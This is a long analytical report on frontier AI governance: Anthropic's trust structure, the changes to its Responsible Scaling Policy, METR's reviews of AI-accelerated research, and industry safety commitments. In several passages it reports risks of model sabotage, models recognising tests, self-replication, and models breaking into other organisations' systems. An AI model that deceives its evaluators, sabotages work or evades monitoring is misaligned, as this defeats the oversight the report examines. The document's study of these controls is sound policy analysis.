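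The lawyers' point also helps explain the override. The trustees choose their own successors, so without an outside check nobody could correct a trust that had become careless or captured. The worry in 2023 was that Amazon and Google, or an activist investor who bought enough shares, would use the override to put profit first. That now looks less likely, since the two companies hold mainly non-voting shares and Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The founders are now best placed to overrule the trust.

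How much this matters depends on how far one trusts the founders. Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. But each holds about 240 million shares, so the 20% each would keep would have been worth roughly $4 billion at the listing price of $83. The case for the trust in 2023 was that people with a financial interest should not have the final say. That argument applies to founders as well as outside investors.

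Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point, according to Head Topics. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly. Nobody has publicly reported a case in which the trust opposed Anthropic's management. The trustees may have changed decisions in private or had nothing to object to. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has formally requested two delays, according to its chair.

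In November 2023, investors and clients asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether Anthropic's board could cause a crisis like OpenAI's. He told them it could not. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, which supports his answer. But a majority of directors normally can, and the share structure does not prevent employees from threatening to leave if they do. Anthropic's employees also own valuable shares, and could start selling some of them on the first day of trading.

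### If the trustees wanted to delay a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model, the trustees think it needs several more months of safety work, and the largest outside shareholders want it released at once. The trustees cannot order a delay. They can advise the board and replace any of their three directors who disagrees with them, but they would still need a fourth director's vote to delay the release.

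If the founders also want the delay, the shareholders cannot block it by voting. They cannot remove the trust's directors, and the founders outvote them in electing three of the others. They can still apply financial pressure by selling their shares, and Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with almost $70 billion due within a year. A long delay would make those bills harder to pay.

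If the founders side with the shareholders, the seventh director decides. If that director supports the trustees, the board can order the delay, and the founders would need the employees' support to overrule the trust. The trustees cannot replace the seventh director without the nominating committee's consent. If the seat is empty and the chief executive still has his tie-breaking vote, the release goes ahead.

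The founders could also fail to reach a majority. Their Class F share would then follow the public's votes, and outside shareholders could decide who fills the three seats that the trust does not control. They could do this only when directors come up for election, which might be too late to affect a particular release.

The trust therefore protects Anthropic well against impatient investors, but much less against its founders. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The trust has little to do while he keeps that promise, but if he or a successor broke it, the trustees could be sure of only three of seven votes.

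As of December 2026, the trust still has a permanent right to fill most of Anthropic's board seats, but the founders have a say over the deciding seat. The trust has not yet had to use its power in a public dispute with management.

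## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it changes the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Anthropic published the first version on 19 September 2023, when no other company had a similar document. Eleven others had followed by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI. Some governments have since based laws on the idea. The best-known part of the policy was a promise to pause developing and releasing more capable models if Anthropic's safeguards were not ready for them, which the company withdrew in February 2026.

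### The promise of 2023

The policy consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic had not yet written some of the standards it promised to meet. Anthropic (2026) says it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

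Anthropic's policy required tests every three months, which were meant to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the danger level in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with training efficiency. After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the lapses, which its policy page still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area the tests could not establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. Outsiders could hardly have found these lapses, so the company deserves credit for disclosing them. But it responded to the missed deadline and the missing buffer by relaxing the requirements in the next version of the policy, which allowed six months between tests and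 had no fixed buffer.

Under the first version, a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help, an ability linked to misalignment, would also have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that triggered only more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought the ability, at the level first set, justified ASL-3. Google DeepMind and OpenAI later downgraded misalignment thresholds of their own.

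### How the clauses changed

Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The table compares the main ones with the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Pause | Security | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic pauses if safeguards are not ready, except in an "extreme emergency" | Specific measures for ASL-3 | No outside input required on assessments of models |
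| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic pauses, but may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Goals for ASL-3 in place of specific measures | Outside experts give input on assessments |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Unchanged | ASL-3 no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Unchanged |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | ASL-3 stays; protection against theft by states becomes a recommendation to the industry | Required for the most capable models if the public report has significant redactions |
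| 3.4, July 2026 | Unchanged, but Anthropic states that it remains free to pause | Unchanged | The trust can also request a review, and must approve the reviewers |

The rule on who may change the policy has stayed much the same. The board approves changes after consulting the trust. In recent versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose them. The trustees cannot veto a change, and nobody else outside the company has a say. The people who made the promise to pause could therefore agree among themselves to withdraw it at any time.

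Williams and Freund found the exception to the pause in version 1.0 very narrow, covering cases such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. In version 2.0, a footnote also allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions if any rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to regulate. So from October 2024 the pause depended on what competitors did, though few people seem to have read it that way.

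Version 2.2 of the policy reduced what the ASL-3 security standard required. Earlier versions had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard had to cover, and the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that theft by its own employees mattered little for the dangers that ASL-3 addressed, since a terrorist was more likely to trick a public model into helping than to steal one. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard, in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 to a model.

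### A model that arrives before its safeguards

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could replace the few specialists able to design a new kind of biological weapon. The company can filter out most dangerous requests, but a foreign intelligence service could probably steal the model.

Under version 1.0, events would have gone roughly as follows:

1. A regular test shows that the model is close to the threshold, ideally well before it gets there.
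2. The model now needs a higher AI Safety Level. Anthropic must first write the security standard for it, because the 2023 policy left that level largely undefined.
3. Anthropic cannot yet meet the standard, so it does not release the model and stops developing more capable ones.
4. Work resumes when the safeguards are ready. Otherwise the board must change the policy or the company must invoke the emergency exception.

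Under version 3.4, the same model leads to a different process:

1. Staff judge that the model has crossed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.
2. Anthropic extends its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use. It also works out the most worrying ways of making such a weapon and shares ideas for detecting them with policymakers.
3. It publishes an analysis of the risk and discusses whether it meets the standard that it recommends to the whole industry, which would probably include security against well-resourced states.
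4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models make the danger unavoidable anyway, the board and the trust must also approve.

The second process does not require Anthropic to stop, whereas the 2023 policy would have required it to wait or find an exception. The only clauses that can still force a delay apply to models that pass a different threshold, for automating AI research. Anthropic must publicly admit that it falls short of its own recommendation, which could embarrass it into waiting.

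### The February 2026 revision

Anthropic begins its explanation with the policy's successes. It says the policy pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, that meeting ASL-3 proved affordable, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

The thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act. It came to think that unclear evidence would persuade nobody, especially when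 US policy favoured competitiveness over safety.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its own highest security standard "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

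Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues mainly that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause because of a conflict it expected to face later. Changing the policy early was more honest than waiting until it had a dangerous model, but it means nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept the commitment.

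### What Anthropic removed and added

Besides the pause commitment, Anthropic removed the detailed requirements for future safety levels, but it kept its existing safeguards. Security that could stop a state from stealing a model, which the old policy had reserved for ASL-4, became a recommendation to the industry.

A less noticed change had more to do with misalignment. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing the wrong aims and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and the accompanying duty. Anthropic was already doing much of the work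 voluntarily, having published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and the new policy added a category for sabotage by models with access to sensitive systems. In that category Anthropic must describe the risk, but proving that it has made the risk acceptable is again only a recommendation.

Anthropic added four things in return.

| Addition | What Anthropic undertakes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
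| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Publish goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and grade its progress | The goals are "not hard commitments" |
| Risk reports | Every three to six months, publish an assessment of its models, including some that it uses only internally | Anthropic judges the risk and chooses what to redact |
| External review | Give at least one independent expert group an almost complete copy of the report and let it publish its comments | Compulsory only for highly capable models, and only if the public version leaves out important information |
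| Appendix on competitors | Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or until it is as careful as its rivals if all of them have strong safeguards | Anthropic judges whether either situation exists |

In the appendix, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is better than its own and costs about the same, though it does not have to delay a model to do so.

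By early April Anthropic had met two of its roadmap goals. It had launched unconventional security research projects, which it calls "moonshots", and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both are substantive, but a company chooses such goals partly because it expects to achieve them.

The risk reports probably add more. They cover some models that the public cannot use, and the Hugging Face incident showed how dangerous such models can be. Staff get a fuller version than the public does. In February Anthropic promised to show the unredacted reports to all employees with regular clearance. In July, citing confidentiality and the company's growth, it reduced this to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted copy for the rest.

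### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he was not a neutral judge. But in defending the revision, he acknowledged that its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause, and he said he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of making them.

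Karnofsky argued that a safety rule works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. The old policy had made several departments cooperate on filters against weapons requests, which they might otherwise have neglected. But Anthropic's leaders thought that models might reach the policy's higher levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to protect a model from state-backed thieves in that time except by pausing, perhaps for years. He expected that a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

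He also thought the old rules distorted the company's judgement. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could shut down development, staff had a strong reason to conclude that it had not. Under the new policy, they could describe a danger without triggering a consequence they considered unreasonable.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but became more positive as they studied it. They compared three options for Anthropic: pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise but using the exception to avoid it, or openly dropping the promise and offering something else. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding anything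 in return.

Anthropic's policy used to start with strong safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards, which the company will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches lead to the same safeguards only if Anthropic can reliably tell what its rivals are doing. When it can't, the new policy leaves the weaker safeguards in place, whereas the old one would have kept the stronger ones.

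Williams and Freund suggest ways Anthropic could easily have made stricter commitments, such as setting a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals or requiring a board vote before releasing any model above a certain level. Competition does not explain why Anthropic left these out, since neither would have required it to fall behind.

The angriest complaint was that Anthropic's staff had privately described the policy as binding. One critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had told them that it constrained the company and that outsiders should hold Anthropic to it. Others said that people had made career decisions on that understanding. Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in this but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Zvi Mowshowitz sided with the critics in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calling the new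 document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and writing that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on.

Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but in public Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anyone who read the whole document could have found the exception and seen that the board could make changes, but most readers would have expected those changes to concern details such as how often to run tests. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also failed to correct people who thought the pause was binding, a belief that improved its reputation. Anthropic followed the policy's rules, which let its board change the text, but it broke a promise that it had let people believe in.

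Anthropic may still delay a model without a rule that requires it. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the February revision among the company's retreats, and Dario Amodei replied by listing costly decisions it had made for safety. These included delaying a model called Mythos and filtering biological requests so aggressively that it annoyed customers. Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions had been expensive, but thought that legitimate outside pressures had forced some of them. The decisions are evidence about Anthropic's present leaders, and their successors could choose differently without breaking the policy.

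### The first risk reports

METR has reviewed both risk reports that Anthropic published in 2026. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding on the risks of AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR criticized the survey's sample size and the wording and lack of detail of its questions, and cited its own research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked how far AI could speed up research before it could do all of the work.

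Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely that they have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. It expects the misalignment it knows about to cause little harm, and expects its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most of what remains. The report also lists ways this assessment could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

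In April the trust gained the power to request an outside review, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it had not requested one for the August report. METR reviewed the report anyway, in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from the internal version, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

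METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, was more critical. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold by then. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

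*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of the August report differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version stated that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97.

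The public statement was accurate as a best guess, but it left out how close the call was and how uncertain. Karnofsky's argument about incentives had led him to expect more candor from Anthropic once admitting it had crossed a threshold no longer meant a pause, yet six months later the public statement was still more reassuring than the private report supported. The company may just have been careless with the wording. But crossing a threshold can be embarrassing even without a heavy penalty, particularly for a company about to sell its shares.

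### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic watches for AI that automates AI research because every other danger could then develop faster than people can prepare for it. It has had trouble defining the threshold for this capability. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of each researcher. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defines it as twice the progress. If a normal year of progress equals a ninefold increase in effective compute, two years of progress in one equals an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

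Under the current version, either of two findings is enough:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

In July Anthropic made the finding on progress harder to reach. The pace must now also be double the fastest sustained pace the company has seen without significant help from AI. Further acceleration must seem "likely", whereas version 3.1 required only that it be possible. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, not cases where AI merely made up for a slowdown from other causes. The reasoning makes sense, but the change took effect one week before the date the August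 report covers.

METR then studied the acceleration with much better access. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, saw data on training and on unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test scores gave a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

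METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of this share. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these estimates little weight because people had answered quickly and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

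The result depends a good deal on unreleased models. Anthropic had estimated a factor of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October. An outsider who looked only at released models would have had much less reason to think the pace had changed.

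These figures do not clearly show that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and the current pace is only about 1.7 times that. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But the estimates are uncertain enough that the true ratio could be above two. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had already been crossed, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

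Readers cannot settle the question themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions at the top and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work.

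Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's findings harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are believable, but they would justify the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic hid for safety and how much for profit. METR could at least disclose that the redactions had removed important evidence, which a company's own report might have made less clear.

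### What the finding obliged Anthropic to do

On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Because the wording was "observe or expect", Anthropic did not have to decide whether the pace had already doubled.

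Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to several kinds of work:

- It must fund and complete its research projects on stronger security.
- It must keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.
- It must test its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings, and try to fool its own tests.
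- Its own staff must become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders whom it pays to look for them.
- It must publish risk reports on all this, subject to review by at least one disinterested outside expert group.

Much of this was already under way, and several of these items were in Anthropic's February roadmap as goals it could revise. The requirement for an outside review is firmer. The trust must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report, with almost no redactions, within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticize the report's conclusions and redactions, but they must keep its confidential information secret. The public could therefore get a trustworthy verdict but little of the evidence, much as it did with METR's assessment.

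Anthropic may also be able to postpone the review. The detailed rules require it when a report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic, which interprets its own policy, could argue that a finding about future models does not make any current model highly capable, though that would be a poor reading of a clause meant to apply at this threshold.

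The finding does not require Anthropic to pause, or to make the strong argument for safety that it recommends to every company at this level. The appendix on competitors would require a delay if Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival would soon have a similar model, but it probably cannot have such evidence while OpenAI and Google are so close behind. Anthropic could also have to delay if every such rival showed that it had contained the risk and Anthropic could not match them, but no company has shown this. Anthropic must still explain in its next risk report, due by February 2027, whether it meets its own recommendations and why the benefits of continuing justify the risk.

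As of December 2026, the policy remains in force, and Anthropic has declared that it has reached the policy's most serious threshold for AI research. The company must now report more and accept outside review, but its own leaders decide whether to slow down or stop.

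## Joint promises by the companies and the laws that followed

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it thought that a company acting alone would only fall behind less careful ones. A joint promise is one answer to that problem, since a careful company loses less ground if its rivals have agreed to be careful too. The leading AI companies made three such promises between 2023 and 2026, each at the request of governments. None carried a penalty, but the second spread the practice of publishing safety frameworks, which California, New York and the European Union have since required by law.

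### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more joined that September, among them Nvidia and IBM, and Apple followed in July 2024. As *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* sets out, the commitments fell into three groups:

- On safety, companies would have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to look for dangers, and would share what they learned with governments and one another.
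- On security, they would protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it) and reward people who reported flaws.
- On public trust, they would label AI-made sound and images, report what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

The commitments addressed misalignment only in their list of dangers to test for, which included models that could copy themselves. The July version applied to models more powerful than any then available, and the September version to models more powerful than a company's own best model. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The White House created no way to check whether they did. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

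### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were narrower and much more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to explain at what point a severe risk would become intolerable and how it would keep the risk below that point. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so. Signatories came from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as the United States, and a few more companies joined later.

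The companies set their own thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had crossed them. No government could penalise a company that broke the promise. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, twelve companies published frameworks, but 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI did not.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so it changed more for companies such as Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. For those three, the important part was the promise not to proceed. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general commitment to pause is hard to reconcile with that promise, but no one has the authority to rule on whether the company broke it.

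### The Accord of September 2026

The third promise followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of text followed by a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

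1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from both the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure the company acts on them.

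The Accord deals with misalignment more directly than the 2023 commitments did, since it mentions alignment by name and covers training as well as release. But it lacks the strongest part of the Seoul text, a level of danger at which a company must stop. It also doesn't establish how good the controls must be. The auditor checks whether they operate as the company intends, so a company with modest controls that work could pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor and no testing method.

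The Accord is not legally enforceable either. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

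Fewer companies signed this time. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Both their companies had joined the two earlier rounds. No Chinese company took part. These absences matter a good deal if a joint promise is meant to stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones.

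### Action under the Accord so far

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House statement:

| What each company undertakes | Deadline |
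|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and schedule for its technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

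The last item is weaker than the others because the statement says only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan adds that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work. The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and stressed the need for standards on how to audit internal safety controls, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. The value of the audits will probably depend on those standards, which the companies under audit will help to write.

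OpenAI and Anthropic already do much of this. OpenAI has a board-level safety committee that can halt a release, a power the Accord does not call for. Anthropic has published outside reviews of its risk reports. The fourth layer could matter more at Google, which has no independent board for AI safety, but its parent company, Alphabet, could presumably comply by giving the job to an existing board committee.

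The Super Intelligence Force, created on 4 October, must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that regular meetings to agree on standards could raise antitrust problems. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

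### How well the companies kept their promises

Researchers have tried to measure compliance, mostly from public documents. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* broke the eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 signatories. A company scored a point only if it had published evidence itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

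OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. The average score was 53.3%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.) They scored highest on labelling AI-made sound and images, with an average of 92.2%, partly because half the companies made no such models and many of those passed by default.

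One of the 30 questions directly concerned staff. The companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, so the researchers checked whether each company had a named team with adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI had a high total score but failed this question, in the same year that it disbanded its Superalignment team.

The frameworks that followed Seoul scored much lower, though on a stricter test. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the nonprofit SaferAI used 65 weighted criteria to compare twelve of them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best clauses from all the frameworks would have scored 54%, so the newness of the science can explain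 only part of the low scores.

SaferAI judged safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", because most companies described research they hoped to do instead of measures they would take. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and several measured risk partly against their competitors. Anthropic scored highest, for the version of its policy that still contained the pause. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

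The most recent assessment is the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories, using public data and information from the companies, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. No company earned an A in any category. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), a Korean newspaper report, lists overall grades of C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta, and F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

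The institute also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or abandoned the "red lines" at which they had said they would stop development. The institute is an advocacy group with its own reasons to reach that conclusion, but anyone can confirm the weakening at Anthropic and Google DeepMind by comparing versions of their policies. The lowest grades in the table deserve more caution because xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, so the panel had less information about them. Mistral also objected that the method did not suit companies that let users download their models.

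### What the scores miss

A company's documents can understate what it does, especially on security, where disclosure can help an attacker, but they can also overstate it. xAI's framework committed it to share test results, but the company released its model Grok 4 without a model card. An earlier draft of the framework included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version in August 2025, a month after releasing the model.

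Scores also depend on what the scorers choose to count. SaferAI placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's document made more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which looked at what companies did as well as what they committed to, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. An explicit commitment can also be a poor one, since a company gets credit for defining a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything.

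The most serious problem is that the questions may leave out the danger that matters. None of the 30 questions about the 2023 commitments covered whether a company isolated and monitored its own tests, so OpenAI's first-place ranking gave no warning of the Hugging Face incident.

An auditor with inside access could do better, but would first have to decide what a vague promise requires. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* describes three approaches, and auditors under the Accord will have to choose among them. A reviewer can grade the commitments as written, which leaves much room for interpretation. Alternatively, the reviewer can translate them into specific controls and check each one, or assess how mature the company's processes are. The paper suggests that specific controls might improve compliance as well as measurement, since staff find them easier to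 follow.

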